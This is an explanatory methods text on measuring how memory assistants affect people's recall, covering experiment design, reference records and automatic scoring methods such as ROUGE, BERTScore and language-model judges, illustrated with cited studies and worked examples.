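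Under intention to treat, the analysis has to include every stored conversation, even those the wearer never asked about. Suppose 30 wearers each answer questions about ten stored and ten held-back conversations, and the share of facts a person recalls has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across conversations. If the benefit is similar for everyone, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about six points. But if the earpiece improves recall by ten points only for the conversations people ask about, and they ask about a quarter of them, the average gain is 2.5 points and the experiment needs nearly 160 wearers for the same chance of detecting it.

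Holding back half of the conversations makes the earpiece less useful than the finished product would be, so wearers may consult it less. The design also misses any effect that applies equally to both halves. If people pay less attention to every conversation because they expect to be able to ask the earpiece about it later, recall falls in both halves and the difference between them may not change. To detect that loss, the researcher could randomly give some participants a recorder that can't answer questions, and compare their recall with the earpiece wearers' recall of held-back conversations.

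## Recall as an outcome: what to count and against which record

An experiment that compares stored conversations with held-back ones needs a recall score for each conversation. The researcher has to decide which kind of remembering to count, how to ask for it, and where the right answers will come from.

### Four outcomes

An evaluation of a memory assistant can measure four outcomes. Retrieval accuracy is how often the assistant returns the right answer. Aided performance is how much the person gets right while using the assistant, and unaided recall is how much the person can report later without it. Confidence is how sure the person feels.

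An assistant can improve aided performance while damaging unaided recall. Suppose Ruth hears twelve instructions from a physiotherapist. Without an assistant, she repeats them to herself on the way home and can report six a week later. With an earpiece that recorded the appointment, she doesn't bother to repeat them. A week later the earpiece can find eleven of the instructions, and she reports ten with its help, but only four when its battery is flat, two fewer than if she had never used it. That may be a good exchange for exercises she does at home with the earpiece in, but it is a bad one for a movement she must avoid when she slips on the stairs.

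Such a loss is plausible. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, a psychologist's study of personal memory using 24 years of diary entries, Storms (2024) suggests that writing an event down may speed up forgetting because the event is now stored elsewhere. Storms cites research in which taking photographs on a museum tour impaired people's memory.

Retrieval accuracy is a poor guide to how well people perform with an assistant. A person can ignore a right answer, as many participants did in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment. A wrong search result can also help, and Vemuri, Schmandt and Bender's *iRemember* (2006) counts a search as successful if it reminds the user of the answer, even when the recording it finds does not contain that answer.

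### Free recall, cued recall and recognition

In a free recall test, the researcher asks an open question, such as "What did the physiotherapist tell you?" In a cued recall test, the question contains a hint, such as "What did she say about stairs?" In a recognition test, the person chooses from the answers offered, as in "Did she tell you to lead with the left leg or the right?"

People usually score lowest on free recall because they have to remember both the topic and the detail without a prompt. Someone who reports nothing about stairs may still answer the question about stairs correctly. Free recall therefore understates what a person could remember with a prompt, but it is closer to situations where nobody prompts them, such as telling a spouse about the appointment.

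Guessing raises scores on recognition tests. On a test with four options per question, a person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% on average. If an assistant raises that person's knowledge to 60%, the average score rises to 70%, so a 20-point gain in knowledge appears as a 15-point gain in the score.

### Confidence as evidence of recall

Zulfikar and colleagues asked Memoro's users how confident they were in their recall. They justified this measure by citing *Are memory self-efficacy and memory performance related?* (Beaudoin and Desrichard, 2011), a meta-analysis of healthy adults which found that memory self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to remember, is correlated with actual performance.

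Across 107 studies, Beaudoin and Desrichard found a real but very weak average correlation of 0.15 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.17) between how good people believe their memory is and how well they perform. Differences in belief account for only about 2% of the variation in performance (0.15 squared). If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two randomly chosen people will have the better score about 55% of the time. The correlation was stronger when people judged their ability at a particular task rather than their memory in general, and stronger for recall than for recognition.

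Even a strong correlation between people's confidence in their memory and their actual recall would not justify using confidence as the measure. The correlation compares different people, while an evaluation has to measure how a device changes the same person's recall. People with good memories are probably confident because they have noticed that they forget little. A device could raise someone's confidence without changing their memory.

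*How does memory self-efficacy affect source memory within a reality monitoring task?* used laboratory studies to test whether people's belief in their memory affects how accurately they tell things that happened from things they imagined. People with more belief in their memory were more accurate, but shifting that belief did not change their accuracy.

Belief could still affect memory if confident people keep trying for longer, an explanation Beaudoin and Desrichard (2017) examined in *Memory Self-Efficacy and Memory Performance in Older Adults*. But an assistant might have the opposite effect, because a wearer who trusts the earpiece has less reason to search their own memory.

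Confidence in a single answer is more informative than a general belief. In the diary study, Storms rated the certainty of each estimated date, and more certain estimates had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.44. A researcher can use such ratings to learn whether an assistant makes people surer of wrong answers, but must know which answers are wrong.

### A month of daily photo summaries

In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) checked people's memories of their own lives without observing the remembered events. For four weeks, eleven people aged 19 to 28 wore a clip-on camera that took a photograph every 30 seconds. Each night, software turned the day's photographs into a summary lasting less than a minute. Participants watched summaries for only half of the days, each on the following day.

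Every eighth day, each participant came to a laboratory and listed as many events from the week as they could in eight 30-second rounds. They gave the start time, end time and place of each event. Then, from six large screens showing the week's photographs with the times hidden, they picked one picture for each event. Software gave two points if the picture was taken between the reported start and end times, one if only the day was right, and none otherwise. The researcher stayed behind the screens and received only the scores.

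This procedure measures unaided recall, since nobody could consult the summaries during the test. The analysis covered 737 events. Participants recalled no more events from the days they had reviewed, and their scores for timing were no better. But the evidence of no effect is weak. The results for the number of events were about 2.5 times as likely if the summaries had no effect as if they had one, and the results for timing only 1.7 times as likely. Elagroudy and colleagues call the results "not decisive" but still reject the idea that summaries help, and say they do no harm. With eleven people, a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

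The timing score also sums points instead of averaging them, so ten half-right events score the same as five fully right ones. It therefore mixes how many events people remembered with how accurately they remembered them.

In 75% of cases, participants rated their memory of an event's timing as more accurate than the software did, but the two ratings use different standards. If someone reports dinner from seven to eight and picks a photograph taken at ten past eight, the software marks the answer half right. If the person still thinks both times were correct, the case counts as overrating. The result shows that people are too sure of clock times, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of their memories were false. Participants did have some insight into their accuracy, since their confidence averaged 76 out of 100 for correct times and 57 for wrong ones.

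### Counting keywords after a surprise test

*AR Secretary Agent* tested glasses that record a conversation and later show the wearer a summary. Twelve people heard four three-minute speeches in which the researchers had marked keywords beforehand. Participants wrote down what they remembered, and their score was the share of those keywords they included. Then they read the glasses' summaries and added whatever else came to mind.

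Three or four days later, the researchers asked without warning for the same information about two of the speeches. A surprise test is a good choice because people who expect a test may rehearse, which they would seldom do after an ordinary conversation.

| | Keywords before reading the summary | Added after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, unaware of the memory test | 27.8% | 20.6 points |
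| Same day, told to remember | 29.6% | 17.5 points |
| Same day, allowed phone notes | 56.8% | 2.3 points |
| Three to four days later, all participants | 17.5% | 14.0 points |

The paper's abstract reports a memory improvement of up to 20%, which matches the result for the group that did not know it would have to remember anything. The group with phone notes scored higher before seeing a summary than the other two groups did afterwards. With only four people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the glasses have to compete with a notes app.

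The gain from the summaries is also less certain than it looks. The attempt with the summary always came second, and the researchers counted only additional keywords, so the score could not fall. People often remember a little more on a second try without help. Giving half of the participants a second try with no summary would have shown how much of the 14 points came from the summaries. The researchers also left one speech out of the later test because the glasses had summarised it badly, although an owner of the glasses would get bad summaries too.

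The 17.5% does not show how the glasses affect unaided recall either. Every participant had read long summaries of the speeches on the first day, so there is no score for people who had never used the glasses.

Keyword counting is quick and requires little judgement from the marker, but it can credit false statements and miss accurate paraphrases. One speaker planned to make a luxury ring with a jewellery expert from Switzerland. A literal count would give the point to a participant who wrote that the speaker grew up in Switzerland, but not to one who wrote "he's working with a foreign jeweller".

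### Finding a record outside the laboratory

Researchers could mark those keywords because they had written the speeches. In the field, nobody knows the right answer. To check a wearer's report that a neighbour's flight leaves at six, the researcher needs a reference record, a trusted account of what the neighbour said. Every possible source for this record has gaps and errors, and collecting the record can change the events or the wearer's memory of them.

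| Source | Completeness | Likely errors | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Only events the writer chose | The writer's own misunderstandings | Writing may change the memory |
| Photographs | Places, faces and times, but no speech | Blocked views, or a picture of the wrong event | Bystanders appear in the pictures |
| Audio recording | Speech, where everyone agreed to it | Misheard words | Everyone present has to consent |
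| Another person | What that person noticed | Forgetting, or a version the two have agreed on | Small |
| Staged event | Whatever the researcher planned | Few | The event is not part of the person's own life |

The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar wrote down an event from his life every day for six years, noting who was there, what happened, where and when. He later tested himself by using some of these details as cues for the others. Because he had noted the same four details each time, he could check every answer against the diary. Storms reports that "what" was by far the most effective cue. According to Vemuri and colleagues, Wagenaar's recall dropped sharply over the first year and steadily after that.

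An ordinary diary is harder to check recall against. Storms wrote an entry about every three days, on whatever seemed important, and later judged 64% of the events as remembered. That judgement depended on recalling something that was not in the entry, so the diary could not confirm it. Of the dates, which could be checked, Storms got only 2% exactly right, with an average error of about a year and a half.

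Wagenaar worried that recording an event makes it stand out. Lindsay and Read (2020) describe studies that avoided this problem by advertising for people who had kept diaries years earlier. Diaries that old cannot cover days spent with a new assistant. A diary also contains its writer's mistakes, so someone who mishears a name, writes it down wrong and later recalls the same wrong name will be scored as correct.

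Photographs from an automatic camera do not depend on what the wearer finds important, but they cannot show what a doctor said. The camera is also a burden. Participants in *Pixel Memories* spent 20 to 30 minutes a day charging it, copying files and watching summaries, and three other people left in the first week because they worried about privacy at work.

Researchers should keep the pictures from participants until after the first recall attempt. Talarico (2021), who used old social media posts and phone photographs to study personal memories, found that images evoke more than text, so showing a picture adds strong cues to a free recall test. The picture can also alter the answer. Elagroudy, Khamis and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Privacy Protection Methods of Lifelogs on Remembered Memories*, gave 21 people photo records with details blurred or deleted. They report that participants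 changed their answers more often in recognition than in recall, and that their confidence remained high.

For an assistant that answers questions about conversations, an audio recording is the most useful record. In the *iRemember* study, one researcher recorded conversations with three colleagues for two years but collected only about 27 hours of audio. Speech recognition was far worse then than it is now and got about 70% of the nearest speaker's words wrong, so the researcher had to listen to the recordings.

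Preparing the test took about four times as long as the recordings, or roughly 100 hours of work for 56 attempts at a question. The colleagues answered seven without help and another 29 by searching the recordings. The study therefore measured unaided recall and aided performance separately, but the seven unaided answers are weak evidence of how much people ordinarily forget, because the researcher had picked questions that people would probably fail.

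An assistant's own transcript is a bad reference record for testing recall. Suppose the earpiece transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". If the researcher marks answers against that transcript, a wearer who repeats the error is marked right and one who remembers the true number is marked wrong. The assistant would then get credit for misleading people. A person should check the transcript against the audio recording, at least for the passages in the test.

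Researchers can easily check a participant's recall against a spouse's or friend's, but spouses and friends forget too. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of those shared answers will be right. On the other 32%, the researcher can't tell who is right. If the two have already discussed the event, they may share a mistake, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

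A researcher can also stage a real event and test people's memory of it later. *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) did this with younger and older adults, who described the event freely after delays of days to years. Of the details that could be checked, 93% to 95% were accurate, regardless of age or delay. But people recalled at best about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and the amount fell with age and time.

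This high accuracy is compatible with the overconfidence in *Pixel Memories*. People describing an event freely could leave out what they were unsure of, as in the recall tests Koriat and Goldsmith studied. Elagroudy and colleagues instead asked for start and end times, which people remember badly. In a field study of an assistant, a staged conversation every week or two would provide some answers the researcher knows for certain, alongside the wearer's own less certain ones.

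### Idea units and the Autobiographical Interview

The usual manual way to compare what a person says with the reference record is to divide the record into idea units, the smallest statements that could be true or false by themselves. "Anna's sister is moving to Leeds in May for a hospital job" contains five: Anna has a sister, the sister is moving, the destination is Leeds, the move is in May, and the reason is a hospital job. Someone who recalls "Her sister's off to Leeds in March" gets three of the five and makes one error, the month. Unlike keyword matching, this method gives full credit for correct recall in different words.

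Markers have to agree on where one idea ends and on whether "for work" counts as recalling "a hospital job". Normally two people who do not know which condition an answer came from mark the same sample independently, and the researcher reports how often they agree. Marking by hand takes many hours, which is the main reason to consider automatic scoring.

With a record, idea units give both of the scores that Koriat and Goldsmith distinguished:

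quantity = correct units recalled / units in the record

accuracy = correct units recalled / all checkable units recalled

In the example, quantity is 3/5 (60%) and accuracy is 3/4 (75%). A study should report both, because an assistant could raise quantity while lowering accuracy, for instance by supplying many facts, some of them false.

The Autobiographical Interview, which Brian Levine and colleagues published in 2002, applies similar counting to events with no record. The person describes one event, first freely and then in response to prompts. Scorers divide the account into details. Internal details belong to that event, such as what happened, where, when, and what the person saw or felt. External details include general facts, other events and repetitions. In "We had lunch by the river and Tom ordered fish; he always liked fish", the lunch, the river and Tom's order are internal,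 and the fact that he always liked fish is external.

*Dissociable age effects across AM tasks*, a paper on ageing and autobiographical memory, describes a simpler scale that runs from 0 for no memory to 3 or 4 for a specific event with some context. The paper notes that researchers have used different prompts and seldom tested how the prompt affects the number or type of details, so it is safest to compare scores only when the prompts were the same.

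Without a record, these methods measure how rich an account is. Tom's fish counts as an internal detail even if Tom ordered soup or was not there. Rich accounts may well be accurate, given what Diamond and colleagues found, but their participants had no assistant to supply false details. A wearer who reads a faulty summary before the interview may describe the lunch, including the fish, more vividly and score higher because of the assistant's mistake. With a record, researchers can check the same details and find the error. TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory* explains that the researchers who staged the experiences split each account into details and checked every verifiable one against what had happened. They found at least one error in the accounts of 76% of participants.

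## Scoring recall by text similarity

Software can compare a person's recall with the reference record, which is slow to do by hand. Some methods compare words, some compare meanings, and some check facts one at a time. They can rank the same two answers differently.

Suppose the record of a conversation contains "Anna is flying to Oslo on Tuesday". A week later, one participant reports, "On Tuesday Anna travels to the Norwegian capital" (recall A). Another reports, "Anna is flying to Oslo on Thursday" (recall B). Recall A is correct, but recall B puts the flight two days too late.

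### The scoring pipeline

Whatever the method, the work has four steps:

1. Transcribe the recall and tidy the text.
2. Split the record and the recall into units, such as words, facts or events.
3. Compare the units.
4. Combine the comparisons into a score for each conversation, then average each person's scores within each condition.

Transcription errors can look like memory errors. In *Applying speech technologies to assess verbal memory* (Holmlund, Chandler and colleagues, 2020), 104 adults listened to short stories on a mobile device and retold them aloud. Google's speech recognition got 17% of the words wrong for healthy volunteers and 44% for people with serious mental illness. This barely affected the recall scores, probably because most errors fell on short words such as "is" and "the". But if the software transcribes "Tuesday" as "Thursday", the person loses credit for a fact they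 remembered, so names, numbers and days are worth checking against the audio.

Holmlund and colleagues also built a recogniser tuned to the vocabulary of their stories, which cut the overall error rate from 23% to 10.5%. But a recogniser tuned to the words of the record may transcribe a participant's wrong word as the right one.

Tidying usually means lowercasing the text and removing punctuation and hesitations such as "uh". It also helps to write numbers consistently. Replacing pronouns with names helps too, because "she's going there on Tuesday" means little once software has separated it from the sentence before.

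The size of the units depends on what the researcher wants to know. For *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to copy out stories of about 1,500 words and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. A typical story had 13 events, so each event averaged more than a hundred words. Units of that size work for finding out which episodes of a story someone remembers, but they are too large for a study of flight times, because one wrong day hardly changes a passage of a hundred words. GPT-4 can split the same text differently on different runs, so Panela and colleagues suggest combining several runs.

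### Word overlap

The simplest comparison counts shared words:

precision = words in the recall that also occur in the record / all words in the recall

coverage = words in the record that also occur in the recall / all words in the record

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Computer scientists call the second quantity "recall", but "coverage" avoids confusion with a person's memory. F1 is a kind of average that is low if either quantity is low. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match.

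Recall A has eight words and shares four of them with the record ("on", "Tuesday", "Anna" and "to"). Its precision is 4/8, its coverage is 4/7 and its F1 is 0.53. Recall B shares six of its seven words with the record, so its precision, coverage and F1 are all 0.86. Ignoring the words "is", "to", "on" and "the" lowers the F1 scores to 0.44 and 0.75, but Recall B, the wrong answer, still scores higher.

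ROUGE, a family of measures for scoring summaries, mainly uses coverage. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the record. BLEU, a measure for scoring translations, uses precision instead. It averages the precision for sequences of one to four words by multiplying the four values and taking the fourth root, and it lowers the score of very short texts.

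| Measure | Recall A (right) | Recall B (wrong day) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.81 |
| Facts (who, where, when) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Every measure of wording scores the wrong answer higher, and the gap is largest for measures that depend on word order, because recall A begins with the day. BLEU gives recall A zero because that recall shares no three-word sequence with the record, though some versions of BLEU add a small correction to avoid exact zeros. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

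*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) uses BLEU as one of two scores for how well people retell a story they have read for five minutes. A retelling of a whole story will share some word sequences with the original, so the score will rarely be zero, but it depends heavily on wording. BLEU is also based on precision, whereas the task is to recall as much as possible. Word overlap makes more sense when the exact words matter, as with a poem or the name of a medicine.

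Holmlund and colleagues used an even simpler measure, the number of different words from the story that appeared in the retelling. Because they did not divide this count by anything, saying more can never lower it.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

To give credit for paraphrase, researchers can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

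cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow that represents the list a, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The result is 1 when the two arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The following ones are invented.

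| Text | Invented embedding | Length | Cosine with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Recall A | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Recall B | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | (12 + 2 + 6) / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
| "The boiler needs a new valve" | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | (2 − 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

With a real model, either recall might score higher. Both scores would rise when the texts are about the same things, whatever words they use. But a researcher cannot tell from a score of 0.95 whether any detail is wrong, or which one, because no single number in an embedding stands for a detail such as the day of the week.

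Panela and colleagues instead compared embeddings by Spearman correlation, which replaces each number in an embedding with its rank so that a few extreme numbers do not dominate. They tried four embedding models and found that raw scores varied by model. A score of 0.6 from one model is therefore not equivalent to 0.6 from another, so a study should use a single model throughout.

Embeddings can also represent single words. Holmlund and colleagues used Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of the recall would have to move in embedding space to become the words of the record. "Dad" is close to "father", so substituting one for the other adds little to the distance. A smaller distance means a better recall. They then combined this distance with the number of shared words in a regression fitted to predict human ratings.

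### Matching words in context with BERTScore

BERTScore, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives each word an embedding that depends on the rest of its sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Each word in the record is then paired with the most similar word in the recall, and vice versa. If the record has m words r₁ to rₘ and the recall has n words c₁ to cₙ, then

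coverage = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

and F1 combines the two as before. The symbol "maxⱼ" means the highest value across all the words of the recall.

In recall A, "flying" can now match "travels", and "Oslo" can match "capital". Suppose, again with invented values, that the best matches for the record's seven words are 0.95 for "Anna", 0.60 for "is", 0.85 for "flying", 0.90 for "to", 0.80 for "Oslo", 0.95 for "on" and 0.95 for "Tuesday". The average is 0.86. In recall B, suppose that six words match perfectly and "Tuesday" matches "Thursday" at 0.90, for an average of 0.99. Recall B still scores higher despite giving the wrong day, because weekdays occur in the same kinds of sentence and so tend to get similar embeddings.

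Zhang and colleagues offer an option to weight rare words more heavily. Each word's weight is −log(p), where p is the share of reference sentences that contain it. This would reduce the influence of "is" and "to" in the example. But answering "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" would still get most of the credit for the day, however heavily it was weighted.

### Best match for events

Panela and colleagues applied the same idea of best matches to whole events. Twenty adults read three stories from the comedian Trevor Noah's memoir and retold each one aloud immediately afterwards. For each event in the story, the researchers took the highest similarity to any part of the retelling, then averaged over the events:

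score = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(eᵢ, pⱼ)

where e₁ to eₘ are the events in the record, p₁ to pₙ the parts of the recall, and s is any similarity measure. The method gives credit for an event wherever it comes in the retelling.

The table shows the calculation for a short conversation, again with invented similarities. The person remembered the trip and the cat but forgot the key.

| Event in the record | "Anna's off to Norway on Tuesday" | "Her brother's looking after the cat" | Best match |
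|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is flying to Oslo on Tuesday | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Her brother will feed the cat | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The spare key is under the blue pot | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.65 |

The forgotten key still adds 0.30 to the total because the scoring uses the closest match in the recall, even when nothing in the recall is about the key. A raw score of 0.65 therefore does not mean the person remembered 65% of the conversation.

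### The baseline from unrelated records

Researchers find out how much of a score comes from such accidental matches by comparing the same recall with records of something else. Panela and colleagues scored each retelling against the two stories it was not about, and all four embedding models gave clearly higher scores for the right story. Without that comparison, the scores could have reflected only a general likeness between any two pieces of English storytelling.

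A baseline b also gives the scale a meaningful zero:

adjusted score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If the recall about Anna scored 0.28 on average against unrelated conversations, its adjusted score would be (0.65 − 0.28) / 0.72, or 0.51. Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScore with this formula, using the average score of a million random sentence pairs as b. Rescaling makes their scores easier to read but cannot change the ranking, because every text in a language gets the same b.

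Best-match scores need a separate baseline for each recall, because longer recalls have more chances of an accidental match. Suppose the similarity between unrelated passages is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. The best of two such matches averages 0.30 and the best of ten averages 0.37, so a participant who talks for longer would gain 0.07 without remembering more. If an assistant made people more talkative, it would raise their raw scores even if it didn't improve their memory.

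The choice of unrelated record also matters. Anna's mother may know that Anna often flies to Oslo, so she could give a plausible account of a conversation she has forgotten. If the unrelated record came from a conversation between strangers, that knowledge would be counted as recall. A record of another conversation between Anna and her mother is a better baseline because it controls for much of what her mother could have guessed.

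### Checking facts with entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To score recall, the researcher lists the facts in the record and runs the model on each one, with the recall as the first text and the fact as the second. Quantity is the share of those facts that the model classifies as implied by the recall.

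For the Oslo sentence, the facts might be that Anna is travelling, that her destination is Oslo and that she is going on Tuesday. Recall A implies all three, provided the model has learned that Oslo is the capital of Norway. Recall B implies two and contradicts the third. If a participant had said only "Anna is flying to Oslo", the recall would neither imply nor contradict the day. The method can therefore distinguish forgetting the day from getting it wrong, which matters for an assistant that sometimes supplies false answers.

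The researcher measures the accuracy of the recall by splitting it into statements and checking whether the record implies each one. Statements that the record neither implies nor contradicts may be true, so they should not count as errors.

The result depends on the list of facts. If the list also included that Anna is going by plane, recalls A and B would each get three of four. A would miss the added fact because "travels" leaves out the means of transport. The two would then tie on quantity and differ only in accuracy, at 3/3 for A and 3/4 for B.

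### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same checking if the researcher describes the task in ordinary English. In *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a story, a numbered list of its clauses and one participant's recall. For each clause, GPT-4 had to state whether the recall contained the information and copy the passage that did. It then listed the numbers of the recalled clauses.

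In their example, a boy scout gets cramp during a race at a pier and nobody believes his shouts for help. GPT-4 credited one participant with 8 of the 19 clauses, or 42%. Readers can use the copied passages to check those decisions, and some are debatable. GPT-4 gave credit twice for the words "even the scoutmaster looked on", once for the scoutmaster watching and once for his paying no attention. It gave no credit for the clause that sets the race at a pier, although the participant mentioned the pier.

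Summaries are harder to score. When people retold the longest story, which had 130 clauses, some condensed several clauses into one. GPT-4 often counted all the original clauses as recalled, so its average count of recalled clauses was well above the number people had produced. Georgiou and colleagues point out that summaries can also be scored too low, because a one-line summary of a whole story may contain none of its particular clauses and score zero. A rubric should specify in advance whether "she told me her travel plans" counts as recalling the flight.

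Their instructions also covered only which parts of the story were present in the recall, so a participant who added that the boy had broken his leg would not have lost points. To measure accuracy, the researcher needs a second set of instructions for listing the statements in the recall and checking each one against the record.

One advantage of a judge is that researchers can rescore old recalls with a new rubric. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT-4o the corrected transcripts of 28 people, half with mild cognitive impairment, retelling a standard story. The model scored the transcripts once with the questions human raters use and once with a new set.

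A model may not follow a rubric even if it is clear. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine language models label toxic messages. Definitions, examples and other changes to the instructions corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. Judging whether a recall mentions Tuesday takes less interpretation than judging whether a message is toxic, but a model may still apply a different standard from the researchers' for what counts as a mention. Researchers should test the rubric on recalls they have marked by hand before using it on the rest.

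They should also pin the model version, as Georgiou and colleagues did after finding that scores drifted when OpenAI updated GPT-4. And they should remove remarks that reveal the condition, such as "the earpiece told me", from the transcripts given to the judge.

### The share recalled and the share correct

Methods that produce a single symmetric number cannot separate quantity from accuracy. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which can stay the same even when both change.

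Suppose Ruth, the physiotherapy patient, has heard ten instructions. Without an earpiece, she reports five of them and nothing false. Her quantity is 50%, her accuracy 100% and her F1 0.67. With a faulty earpiece, she reports eight of the ten, along with six that the physiotherapist never gave. Quantity rises to 80% and accuracy falls to 57%, but F1 is still 0.67. A researcher who reported only F1 would conclude that the earpiece had made no difference, even though Ruth now believes six false instructions.

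Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy*, link the two measures to two ideas of memory. Treating memory as a storehouse naturally leads to counting the items left in it, while treating it as an account of the past leads to checking how well the account matches what happened. The commentary *On correspondence, accuracy, and truth* (1996) points out that accuracy alone can also mislead, because a perfectly accurate memory can be nearly useless. For example, someone who remembers only "Anna is going to Oslo" from an hour's conversation is 100% accurate.

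An experiment on eyewitness memory shows why it is useful to report both. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, assigned 90 mock witnesses to answer brief questions ten minutes after an event, either from a chatbot or in person, or to answer none. A week later, interviewers asked everyone for a full account, which the researchers checked against a list of 111 details. Witnesses who had used the chatbot recalled 51% of the details, compared with 34% for those who had answered no questions. Accuracy differed less, at 89% compared with 85%, so the early questions mainly helped people remember more.

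Both measures treat all facts as equally important. In the storehouse view, as Koriat and Goldsmith put it, it makes no difference whether someone remembers "hat" and forgets "gun" or the reverse. For an assistant that people use at the doctor's, it makes a great deal of difference, and researchers can give each fact a weight:

weighted quantity = total weight of the facts recalled / total weight of the facts in the record

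If a record gives a dose a weight of 5 and four other facts a weight of 1 each, a patient who forgets only the dose scores 4/9, or 44%, instead of the 80% they would score with equal weights. Researchers should choose the weights before they read the recalls, since otherwise they could pick weights that favour the assistant.

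## How far similarity scores can be trusted as measures of recall

Researchers usually test an automatic score by having people mark the same recalls by hand and measuring how closely the two sets of marks agree. Agreement ranges from almost none to about as close as that between two human markers, depending on the method, what people were recalling, and whether the comparison uses individual scores or averages.

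### Agreement with human markers

Panela and colleagues used four embedding models to score spoken retellings of three 1,500-word stories, taking the best match for each story event. Two research assistants also rated recall of each event from 0 (no mention) to 10 (near-verbatim). The participants were 18 to 33 years old, and 53 of the 60 retellings remained after recording faults. Correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.64.

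OpenAI's paid model had the highest figure, but LaBSE, a free one, reached 0.62. Panela and colleagues conclude that paying brings no distinct advantage. That is slightly generous to the free models, because in a second analysis the paid model predicted the ratings somewhat better than any of them. But free models can run on the researcher's own computer, so recordings of private conversations never have to go to a company.

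Whether a recall was compared with the right story or an unrelated one had a large effect, accounting for 76% of the variation in scores that the analysis did not attribute to other factors. But this is an easy test. Researchers studying a memory assistant have to distinguish good from poor recalls of the same conversation, and the correlation with human ratings is better evidence that the scores can do this. Even a correlation of 0.64 means that the two sets of scores share only about 41% of their variation (0.64 squared). Panela and colleagues suggest that their method can replace manual scoring, which seems reasonable for comparing large groups but not for deciding what one person remembered.

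Georgiou and colleagues report much closer agreement for GPT-4's clause-by-clause scoring. Three of them marked 30 recalls of one story by hand, and GPT-4 marked the same recalls. They then used each set of marks to calculate the share of people who had recalled each clause. GPT-4's shares had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of the three human markers' shares and at least 0.90 with each marker's.

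These figures show that GPT-4 can identify which clauses people tend to remember, but they do not test its scores for individuals. If 15 of the 30 people had recalled a clause and GPT-4 had credited the other 15 instead, the share credited with recalling it would still match perfectly. An error that large is unlikely, but smaller ones also cancel out across people. Kleiman and colleagues compared scores for 28 individuals and found a correlation of only about 0.65 between ChatGPT-4o and human raters. On a common measure of reliability, the model scored 0.58 and the human raters 0.57, so some of the disagreement probably came from the raters.

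Automatic scoring of the Autobiographical Interview is harder to judge because there is no record of the event. Van Genugten and Schacter (2024), in *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing*, trained a small language model to estimate how much of each sentence was internal, meaning specific to the event, and how much was external. They trained it on four of five sets of hand-scored accounts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each set had been the test set once.

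The correlation with hand counts ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 for internal details and from 0.33 to 0.80 for external ones. The lowest figure for each type came from young adults imagining future events. Because accuracy varied so much, van Genugten and Schacter advise researchers to score some accounts by hand whenever they study a new population.

They also recommend larger samples, because scoring errors can hide real effects. Suppose an automatic score correlates at 0.6 with people's true recall and its errors are random. A true benefit of 0.3 standard deviations will appear as 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. By the rule that each group needs about 16 / d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations, the experiment needs about 494 people per group instead of 178.

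### Why the same method can work well or badly

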